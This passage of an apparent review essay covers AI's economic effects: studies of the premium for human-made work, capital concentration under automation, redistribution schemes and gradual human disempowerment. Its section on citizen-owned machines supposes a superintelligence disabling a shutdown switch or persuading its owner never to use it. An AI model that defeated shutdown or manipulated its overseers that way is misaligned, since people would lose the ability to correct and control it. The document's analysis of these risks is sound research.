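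Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the beginning of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT was the author and let the rest believe it was Brown. Those told it was ChatGPT rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference. All the readers could then give up part of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. Average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, between the two groups. Both groups were also willing to do about the same amount of typing to read the ending.

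About 37% of the readers said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful. Even among them, the label did not significantly change what they offered. But the readers were already halfway through the story, and a label might matter more to someone deciding whether to start one.

In a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance songs, listeners rated the AI's songs above those made by people (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026). When the researchers disclosed that a song was AI-generated, listeners became less willing to pay for it or hear it again. The effect came mainly from pop listeners. In a separate experiment with only electronic dance music, disclosure did not lower ratings.

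The most informative test varies both the quality of the work and the label. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For comparison, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and could not try the result. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, players said how much of their own money they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game instead of a plain one.

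In the first study, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. Professionals from creative industries did better than amateurs, but players still valued the professionals' games 0.16 standard deviations below the AI's. Both groups had expected to beat the AI.

Telling players whether a human or an AI had designed a game hardly changed the AI's lead. Across the studies, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human ones when players did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, which implies a human premium of less than a cent. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. However, the reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly six cents either way, so the experiment could have missed a premium almost large enough to cancel the AI's lead. The players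 also spent only about a minute on each game and never met its designer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the result applies more to ordinary creative jobs than to markets with stars.

Outside experiments, buyers often have to guess who made something. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if they had chosen it as a favourite. This pattern held for AI-generated pictures too. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated picture as a favourite and believed a person had made it.

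Where labels are missing or false, machine-made work can sell at the premium meant for human work. According to Columbia Business School, research using 28 human and AI images suggests that human artists may be able to keep their prices if they clearly distinguish their work from AI work, though they would need some way to prove the difference.

### Care and advice

People seem more attached to a human source when they want comfort. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine situations such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. Participants then chose a sympathetic reply from one of two decks of cards, truthfully labelled "human" and "AI". The first three studies had 152, 196 and 195 participants. People chose the human deck more often, yet rated the AI's replies as better and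 said these made them feel more heard.

People could choose the human deck for free, so the experiment does not show how much they would pay for it. It may also understate the appeal of human care, because someone had written the replies in advance and nobody was listening. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment that measured the effect of a reply's wording separately from the effect of labelling it as human or AI. AI-written replies generally made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. When the labels were accurate, these effects cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by humans and AI. If AI replies improve, people could feel more heard by AI even when they know it is AI.

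For medical advice, quality may matter more than who gives it. Wenger and colleagues cite a study in which health professionals compared answers from doctors and an AI without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI's in 78.6% of 585 cases. A patient who learned that an AI was much more accurate would have a strong reason to give up the human doctor, or at least to have the AI check the diagnosis.

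The premium for human work looks weakest for things people can enjoy or use without thinking about who made them, such as a casual game or a dance track. It looks stronger when people are buying someone's attention, want a unique object, or enjoy watching a person do something difficult, as chess audiences do. Even then, the money may not reach the people doing most of the work. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of care work, and *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* warns that human care could become a premium service without raising these workers' pay.

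### Could enough compute outweigh the human touch?

Restrepo doubts that the human touch makes any work impossible for machines. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best medical care because a machine provided it. He argues that enough compute could make up for whatever the machine lacked.

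In his model, the value people place on human contact increases the compute needed to replace a worker, which raises the limit on the worker's wage but doesn't remove it. If patients value a nurse's presence so much that replacing her takes ten times as much compute, the limit on her wage is ten times higher.

That reasoning works for services that people buy for their results, but some services are partly defined by who supplies them. Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic". If a family's religion requires a human priest, a ceremony performed by a robot doesn't count, however well the robot performs it. No finite amount of compute can replace the priest, so Restrepo's ceiling doesn't apply and the priest's fee depends on what families will pay.

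In Forethought's essay, Trammell nevertheless expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in labour's share of income without stopping it. A product may lose customers to new products even if none of them can exactly replace it. Coca-Cola Original, for example, fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that singers would one day earn most income, since people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no quantity of yurts could replace. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6% of GDP.

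Time also limits demand. An evening spent at a human concert can't be spent on what machines offer, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might turn down even free concert tickets.

Imas points out that today's rich spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and personal service, and he expects others to do the same as they grow richer. He argues that artisans declined when most households were still too poor to pay extra for handmade goods. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that the rich already spent more on such things in the Dark Ages. People have since become hundreds of times richer, yet they still spend almost none of their income on human performers. This history supports Trammell on performance, but it is weaker evidence about teaching and care. Parents and patients have never had a good enough machine as an alternative, so we don't know how much of their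 spending is for having a person do the work.

### Where the money would come from

People's earnings from serving one another depend on how much other income they have, as well as on how they spend it. A simple illustration, made up for this text and not taken from any of these authors, shows why. Suppose people as a group receive non-wage income K, from dividends or state payments for instance, and earn wages W only by providing services to one another. They spend a fraction h of all their income on those services and the rest on machine-made goods. Then

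W = h(K + W), which gives W = hK/(1 − h).

If K is 10 and h is 0.5, wages are 10. People spend 5 of their original 10 on one another's services, those who earn that 5 spend 2.5 of it on services, and so on, and all these payments add up to 10. With K still at 10, wages are about 1.1 if people spend a tenth of their income on one another's services, and 90 if they spend nine tenths.

Even the 90 would not let the group buy more machine-made goods. Whatever the value of h, the group spends exactly K, its non-wage income, on those goods, because (1 − h)(K + W) = K. By working for one another, people gain the services themselves and can pass money from those with more to those with less. But if machines produce the food and housing, the group can buy only as much of them as its non-wage income will cover. If that income is zero, people earn nothing by working for one another, however much they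 enjoy each other's work.

Wages from these services also shrink as a share of total income if K does. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 1,000 while K stays at 10 and h at 0.5, perhaps because firms put nearly all their profits into more machines. Wages stay at 10 but fall from 10% of total income to 1%.

How K is divided matters too, because people with different amounts of wealth may spend different fractions of it on human services. Trammell expects wealth to become concentrated among people who compete for status by investing rather than by employing others. If those people received most of the non-wage income, h could be much lower than an estimate based on ordinary households' spending.

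## Living from ownership and redistribution

If wages shrink to a negligible share of income, people could still live from owning the machines or from transfers paid by the owners. Owners might also keep some power, since they decide how to use their property. How many people could live this way depends on who owns what when wages stop mattering, and on whether anyone can change the distribution later.

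In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy in which machines can do all the work.

### Why accumulating capital used to raise wages

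A worker can use only so many hammers, so when the rich bought more of them, each hammer earned less, while workers became relatively scarce and earned more. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to owners of wells in a desert. An owner who digs another well gets richer, but if all the owners keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

Economists measure how easily firms can substitute capital for labour with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In the standard production function, doubling capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital income to wages by 2 to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If capital starts with 40% of all income, the doubling cuts its share to 25% when σ is 0.5 and raises it to about 49% when σ is 2.

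The evidence mostly puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. That would help explain why capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

When robots need no operators, the supply of workers no longer limits how many are worth owning. An owner can add a million more, each one keeps most of its value, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel allow that people might still work for very high pay, but saving by the rich would no longer raise everyone else's wages, which is what used to keep inequality in check.

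### Who would own the machines

Capital is distributed much less equally than wages. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Housing makes up about half of the assets of the poorer half of Americans, and cheap houses aren't useful for making chips or robots.

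If only capital earned income, and everyone faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate and got the same return, income inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for illustration. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising, partly because the rich have access to better investments. Young firms often grow fastest while they are still private and closed to small investors. In the United States, the fraction of corporate capital held by private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. One reason is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily assess and that would lose value if the firm published it. Small investors will not pay much for shares in technology they cannot assess, while a large investor can afford to send experts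 to examine it. AI might narrow the gap by making such firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel leave open whether this would outweigh the forces widening it.

In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2024) model an economy where workers can invest but earn lower returns than capitalists, by an estimated 1 to 3 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk. If automation is fast enough for capital to take over the economy, workers end up living partly from capital too, but their consumption grows more slowly than the capitalists' for as long as the gap in returns lasts.

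Bond and Kremens doubted that automation was that fast. They infer from American data for 1970 to 2019 that machines took over about 0.9% of the remaining human tasks each year. They estimate that, with a σ of 0.5, capital's share would approach 100% only if that rate exceeded about 2.4%. Below that rate, capital grows faster than machines take over tasks, so the tasks left to people become valuable enough to keep labour's share stable. The data end before the current generation of AI, so they are weak evidence about the rate in 2026 and even weaker evidence about the rate under superintelligence.

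Inheritance would also matter more. Most people now save from their wages and spend those savings in retirement, so each generation partly starts again. Without wages, children would have only what their parents or the state gave them, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. Poor countries would face a similar problem, because they have caught up with rich ones by combining imported machines with cheap labour. If labour were worth little, each country's income would depend mainly on the capital it already had.

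### Taxing capital

Their remedy is a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily because people tend to care less about money for their heirs than for themselves, so a tax on bequests should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

The tax has to be global because capital can move, and it could move faster in an automated economy. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade. At 100%, this would take less than a year. Land cannot move, but Trammell and Patel put the income from all natural resources at no more than about 5% of the world total, which limits how much a tax on them could raise. They also concede that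 taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, because growth in an automated economy would come mainly from saving.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts both the forecast and the remedy. He argues that for capital's share to reach 100% while labour keeps some value, people must keep accumulating capital forever, which they will do only if each additional machine earns enough. Savers might want 3% a year for waiting, and AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year as better models appear, so new machines would have to earn 33% a year however many already existed. If the return dropped below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

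This is a useful check on models such as Restrepo's, which assume that compute keeps growing. However, the 33% figure is less reliable than it looks, because hardware becomes obsolete when new hardware does more for the same money, and Albrecht himself notes that cheaper investment would lower the return savers need. A capital share that stopped at 80% would also do little to help a household with no capital.

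His argument about the tax concerns the decades when people still earn wages. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, an investment has to earn 10% before tax, so nobody builds machines that would earn 7%. Workers then have less equipment and lower wages. A worldwide tax does not prevent this, because savers can spend their money instead of moving it abroad.

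That is a good reason to expect a capital tax to lower wages, but workers would also receive whatever the tax paid for. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital* and adds that the argument about wages loses its force once labour has stopped mattering. Bond and Kremens compare the tax with slowing automation down. In their model, the government can guarantee workers 30% of national income by taking 30% of the return on capital. If it instead slows automation until workers earn that share without redistribution, and σ is 0.5, the long-run return on capital falls by 51%, which reduces growth more than the tax does. Taxing and redistributing is therefore better in their model than the restrictions on automation that Korinek and Suh considered.

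A consumption tax might do even less damage. In a passage added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. It could keep people comfortable, but it would let a few owners end up with nearly all the capital.

### Why human ownership might not last

Zvi's more basic objection is that the debate over taxes assumes people still own the capital, understand enough to manage it, and live under a government able to collect taxes. He thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusions follow from these premises, but that the premises are unlikely to hold. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law when facing a superintelligence to waving a crayon-written claim of ownership at the sea.

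Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who developed the idea of gradual disempowerment, makes a similar charge against economists in general. In remarks that Zvi quotes, he mocks people who accept that their labour may lose its value but assume that their shares in AI companies never will. Economic models usually take property rights as given. A share is an entry in a register. It has value because the company pays dividends to whoever the register names, and courts enforce this. Conquest, revolution and land reform have wiped out many such entries. Trammell and Patel's own tax would also override existing claims, and Zvi calls heavy taxation of wealth the "nice" case of not respecting private property.

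Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model, not trying to cover every consequence of AGI. That scope is reasonable for an economics essay, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether buying shares now would protect their grandchildren.

Machines could also come to control most wealth without anyone breaking the law. AI systems generally cannot own property, but companies can. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires a company's directors to be human, but a board may follow an AI's recommendation every time. If a foundation, which has no shareholders, owns the company's shares, there may be no human with a claim to the profits.

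A rich person could also set up a trust and tell the trustees to take all investment advice from an AI and to spend only on a stated purpose, such as scientific research. Some American states let such a trust run for centuries. Foundations in the United States must normally spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but one that spent only the minimum and earned a 20% return would still grow by 14% a year.

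The most ordinary way for people to stop deciding how their money is used is to delegate those decisions to an AI. For example, someone asks an AI to manage their savings and never changes the default setting, which reinvests the gains. They still own the money and can withdraw it. The AI could be perfectly aligned in all of these cases.

Legislatures might also let AI systems own property outright. Zvi notes that some people favour this as a way to give AI a stake in the legal system. He expects AI systems would then acquire nearly all capital, even if they respected every human claim, because the AIs given the job of seeking the best returns would get them.

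### The landed aristocracy

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* uses the Industrial Revolution to test the idea that humans could keep power as a class of owners. At the start, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and new industries needed huge investments. Yet within one or two centuries, they had lost their dominance almost everywhere that industrialised, in many countries without violence.

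The essay's first explanation is that capital changed form. Factories and railways offered higher returns than farmland and could expand far more, so people who started with much less overtook the landowners. An aristocrat who had spread his money over the whole economy would have done better, but most of the growth came from firms that did not exist when he made his choice. Someone who buys an index fund today has the same problem, because the fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups, some of which grow large on very little outside money.

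Investors also lose out because they know less than the people they finance. Suppose two AI-run firms apply for the same loan, and one could afford 10% interest while the other could afford 50%. A lender who wants to lend to both but cannot tell them apart has to charge 10%, so the second firm keeps the other 40 percentage points. If this happens often enough, wealth builds up with whoever understands the business better, which under superintelligence would be the machines.

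Some readers of the essay pointed out that many descendants of European nobles are still rich. Others replied that these are the survivors of a much larger class. Both may be right, and the surviving families are a fair example of people staying comfortable after losing control. Another commenter gave a better reply, which is that aristocrats had no loyal industrialists working for them. If people have AI systems that are fully aligned with them and as capable as any others, they do not have to outthink the machines, because some of them are working on their behalf. The historical comparison is therefore most relevant to a world in which alignment is partial or loyal AI is less competitive.

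### How reinvestment dilutes human wealth

Even with secure property and equal returns, human owners would become poorer relative to funds that never spend anything. Suppose people consume 3% of their wealth every year, while machine-run funds earn the same return and reinvest all of it. The ratio of human to machine-run wealth would then shrink by 3% a year, halving in about 23 years and falling to a thousandth of its starting level in about 230 years.

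The rate of return doesn't affect these figures, because it raises both kinds of wealth equally, but the starting shares do. If people began with 99% of all wealth and the funds with 1%, their shares would be equal after about 150 years, and people would hold about 8% after 230. Earning lower returns than the funds would have a similar effect to spending. If the machine-run funds earned 3 percentage points more than human investors, the ratio of people's wealth to the funds' would halve in roughly 25 years even if people consumed nothing. Three points is the top of the range that Bond and Kremens estimate for the gap between capitalists' and workers' returns.

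The return does decide whether people become richer or poorer in absolute terms. At 5% a year, human wealth grows by nearly 2% a year after consumption. After 230 years, people would own and consume almost 70 times as much as at the start, even though their share of the world's wealth would have dwindled. At a return of 2%, they would spend some of their capital each year and have less than a tenth of it left after 230 years.

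A small share of a vast economy could make everyone rich. Zvi argues that a very small tax would be enough. Paying 8 billion people $20,000 each per year would take $160 trillion, which is more than today's world output of roughly $110 trillion. In an economy 100 times as large, it would take about 1.5% of output. At the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, the economy would reach that size in about 28 years.

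These calculations assume that what people need won't become more expensive. If Epoch AI is right about land and energy, people with a shrinking share of wealth could be outbid for both.

Zvi would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a much longer life while other people owned galaxies. Patel finds inequality on that scale hard to justify even if nobody is poor. Zvi does accept one reason to worry about it, that great wealth turns into political power. Someone with a comfortable income but no influence has to rely on the people or machines in power not to take that income away.

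### Who has to keep agreeing to pay

A government could stop the dilution with a small annual tax on machine-run wealth, paid out to people. In the example, the tax rate that holds the ratio steady is 3% multiplied by people's share of all wealth. That is 1.5% a year if people own half of all wealth and 0.6% if they own a fifth. Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending requirement. Forcing the funds to spend 3% a year, as people do in the example, would also hold the ratio steady, though Zvi objects that this could lead to enormous waste. Either rule would have to stay in force for as long as people wanted to keep their share.

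*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main proposals for sharing the gains by how much control over capital they give citizens. Control matters because it affects how many others must keep cooperating for citizens to receive the money.

| Scheme | Who holds the capital | Who has to keep agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | The donors |
| Basic income | Private owners | The legislature, and taxpayers who could resist or leave |
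| Basic income from a tax on compute | Private owners | The same, plus other countries that could host the data centres |
| Public wealth fund | The state | Each new government, and the courts and companies that honour its shares |
| Shares for every citizen | Citizens | Courts and companies, and citizens who might sell |
| Citizen-owned machines with off switches | Citizens | Almost nobody, if the switches work |

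A universal basic income pays everyone cash. Its critics worry that the state will stop paying once it no longer needs people's work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour it does not value highly. The precedent is only partial, because those countries still have many taxpayers who work and expect to grow old. A basic income also has to grow with the economy to keep its value relative to everything else. If the law fixes the amount, supporters have to win an increase every few years.

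Redistribution becomes harder to fund as wages shrink, because governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study this erosion of the tax base. Governments could tax compute instead, since data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide. But in Restrepo's model nearly all income eventually comes from compute, so a tax on it would in effect be a tax on capital, with the same effects on growth and the same risk that owners move the machines elsewhere.

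Through a public wealth fund, the state owns shares and receives dividends like any other shareholder, wherever a company moves. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. In the ImpactAlpha interview *Joseph Blasi*, Blasi proposes a national AI fund and several state funds on the Alaskan model that could borrow money to invest in AI infrastructure. Such a fund might also invest in private markets that are closed to small savers. Citizens still depend on whichever government is in power, which could spend the capital or keep the dividends.

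Giving every citizen their own shares, often called *universal basic capital*, removes that intermediary. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that payments rise with the total stock of capital, so nobody has to vote for an increase. Shares also come with votes, and Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* favours spreading ownership in advance because this also spreads political power. But people can sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many quickly sold them for very little. A ban on sales would prevent this, but the state would have to enforce it. Funds that reinvested their dividends would also dilute the holdings of citizens who spent all of theirs.

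Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out shares when it could pay cash and let people buy their own. One answer is that many people would save too little. Another is that widely held capital protects everyone from a few owners who might otherwise dominate society. Because everyone shares that benefit, each person has too little reason to buy shares for the sake of it.

Trammell and Ho consider an extreme form of control, in which citizens each own some machines and can physically shut them down. Owners could then switch off a power plant or a robot factory, much as workers strike now, without depending on a court. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that putting destruct mechanisms in critical infrastructure would be very dangerous if done badly. The arrangement would work only if a superintelligence running the factory could not disable the switch or persuade its owner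 never to use it.

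## How institutions come to need people less

Nearly every scheme for sharing the wealth of an automated economy needs a legislature, a court or a government to keep honouring it. These institutions have had practical reasons to treat people reasonably well, because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove those reasons one by one, so that humanity loses control of its future without any machine trying to seize it.

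### Losing influence without a takeover

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though imperfectly and with terrible exceptions. People keep these systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems depend on their labour and judgement. A café has to pay its baristas enough to keep them, and it has to please customers, who have money because other employers need their work. This works even if nobody involved cares about anyone else. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for work, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people.

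Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. Even the most brutal governments needed human soldiers, farmers and clerks. Ideologies that ruined the communities that adopted them tended to disappear with those communities.

AI could weaken people's influence as workers and as customers. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work, and so does a boycott if the boycotters account for a tiny part of a company's sales. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because each decision to replace people can make sense to whoever makes it. A company that has a person approve every decision may lose customers to a faster one that does not, and a country that keeps human analysts may fall behind a rival. It can happen even if the AI systems follow their instructions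 faithfully, because the problem is what companies and governments have reason to ask of them.

Institutions can correct one another, as when governments regulate companies and voters replace governments, but companies can also use their money to influence governments and voters. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies whose profits grow as wages shrink could likewise spend more on lobbying, win favourable laws and grow further.

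Even a policy that solves an economic problem can create a political one. Suppose a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays everyone an income. Nobody is poor, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on its payments, so they lose their economic leverage over the government and it gains leverage over them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep a lot of wealth and may be richer than ever, but their share of economic influence and decision-making keeps shrinking. Elections continue and public services may improve, but politicians pass laws that AI systems drafted and few people understand. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The state might treat its citizens as a security risk and take away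 basic freedoms.

The paper warns that the process could be permanent and could end in extinction, and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it. Extinction would require absolute disempowerment, which, unlike relative disempowerment, depends on unsettled questions about whether people could still afford land and energy.

### What citizens have had to bargain with

The state is the best example for examining the argument in detail because it has depended on people in several separate ways. AI would not necessarily end all these forms of dependence at once.

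A government funded by taxes on wages and businesses has a reason to want an educated, healthy population that is free to start companies. It also needs most people to pay without resistance, which gives them some standing to ask for something in return. If AI systems produce most of the output, most tax revenue will come from their owners.

In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel used a field experiment to test whether taxation makes people demand a say in government. The experiment took place in a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where most residents had never had to pay a formal tax. The government sent collectors to some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. The share of property owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit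 an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%.

This is good evidence about how citizens behaved, but it does not show that the government gave them more power. In a 2019 draft of the study, *Building State and Citizen*, Weigel argues that people took part because tax collection showed them that the state was capable, so trying to influence it seemed more worthwhile. A government with plenty of AI might look very capable without taxing anyone. If Weigel is right, its citizens might still turn up to meetings, but they would have less to withhold if it ignored them.

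Soldiers and police can refuse to use force against the public. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to suppress the crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government that relies on human troops has to avoid provoking them or the families they come from. Autonomous weapons would have no families and would probably obey whoever controlled them. AI surveillance could also help a government find the organisers of a protest before it began.

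Officials have a less visible form of the same power. A clerk can delay an unjust order, an inspector can leak it, and a judge can interpret it narrowly. Replacing them with AI would also have benefits, because officials can use their discretion to take bribes as well as to show mercy. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated government to be more efficient and less corrupt at the lower levels, but they fear that AI-written law could become so complicated that people could not use it without an AI's help.

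Finally, states need ordinary people to cooperate, because no government has enough police to force everyone to obey every law every day. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that governments have had to let people move around freely because they needed them to get to work.

Duvenaud expects people without jobs to have more time to protest than ever, and AI to help them organise. He thinks governments would respond by restricting civil liberties, because a state could not function if 30% or 40% of its people could spend every day blocking roads. Since he already predicts a surge of protest, it would not count against his theory unless a government responded by giving the protesters lasting power.

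### The intelligence curse

Some states already get much of their income from rents, such as oil profits, instead of from taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*. Resource-rich countries also tend to have slower growth, more poverty or less democracy than other countries, a pattern known as the *resource curse*. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict in their 2025 essays, *The Intelligence Curse*, that AI will have a similar effect, because states and companies that earn their money from it will lose the incentive to invest in people.

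A government that taxes wages, for example, recovers some of the cost of a school when the pupils grow up and earn more. If the pupils will never earn anything, it gets none of that money back. Many people who think human jobs will last expect parents to still want human teachers. That may be true, but Drago and Laine point out that someone has to be willing to pay for them.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, public services expanded quickly, and early childhood deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, early childhood deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the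 oil money.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan had reason to fear one. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people under advanced AI, because a government with autonomous drones and near-total surveillance would have less to fear and could take back whatever it had conceded.

They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse for two other reasons. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some incentive to develop the rest of the economy, while AI keeps improving. And oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. But the curse could also be weaker, because a government controls the oil under its territory, while AI companies might compete until most of the benefit went to their customers, leaving less profit for anyone to live on.

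Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue as an early warning. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The test has a weakness, though. Norway and the Congo get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources, yet Norway is among the best places in the world to live and the Congo is among the poorest.

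### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Oil states may differ from other states in many ways besides oil, so comparing the two is not enough to show that oil harms democracy. Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, therefore used the timing and size of oil discoveries, which depend largely on geology. He found that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend three decades later. The estimates were less precise when he measured oil per person.

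Tsui's summary of the research, *More oil, less democracy* (Naked Capitalism, 2011), gives a figure of about 15 points for countries that were not already democracies. That is about the difference between Saudi Arabia and the somewhat less autocratic Bahrain. In existing democracies, oil had essentially no effect.

The main challenge to the resource curse was Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that lasting features of a country, such as its history, could explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. To rule this out, they compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no resource curse, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that many versions of their analysis pointed to a "resource blessing".

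Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that before the late 1970s, oil made no clear difference to whether autocracies became democracies. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil democratised at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil democratised at more than twice the rate of those with it. When the researchers counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year as having significant oil, the ratio was five to one.

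They also found a flaw in the argument that most oil states had become more democratic over time and so had not suffered. Other countries had become more democratic much faster, which researchers cannot see if they study only oil states.

Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments took a larger share of the oil profits. A few foreign companies had controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept much of the profit. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate they cite, nationalisation raised the government's share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. They admit they cannot prove this explanation. If they are right, the political effect of AI will depend on whether governments or companies collect the profits. A government that collects little may still need its taxpayers, although it may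 also have to give way to the companies.

The average effect was modest. In one version of their model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. When they assumed that oil's effect began in 1984 instead of 1980, the score fell by 4.7 points. They estimate that oil explains between 3% and 4.5% of the variation over time in the democracy scores of the countries it affects. They consider these figures too low because their models also include democracies, where other studies find no effect.

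Later research has not settled the dispute. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of many studies and found a negative relationship between oil and democracy overall, but one that varies considerably by region and type of institution. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and civil liberties.

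For people who already live in democracies, the most relevant test is Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*. They studied 12 countries, taking as the event the peak of oil discoveries, after which new finds become rarer. For each country, they built an artificial twin from a weighted average of countries that had not had such a peak. The estimated effect in year t is

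effect = Y − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ)

where Y is the country's democracy score that year, Y₁ to Yₙ are the scores of the comparison countries, and the weights w are never negative and add up to one. The researchers chose the weights so that the twin closely resembled the real country before the event. If a country then scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 while its twin scores 0.6, the estimated effect is −0.2. To see whether a gap that large could be chance, they repeated the exercise on the comparison countries, as if each had also had a peak.

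On average, democracy was 8% lower than in the artificial twins. But India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. This supports Tsui's finding that oil does not harm existing democracies, although the sample of 12 countries includes very few of them. Democracy in Gabon was also unharmed, apparently because of political reforms after the peak.

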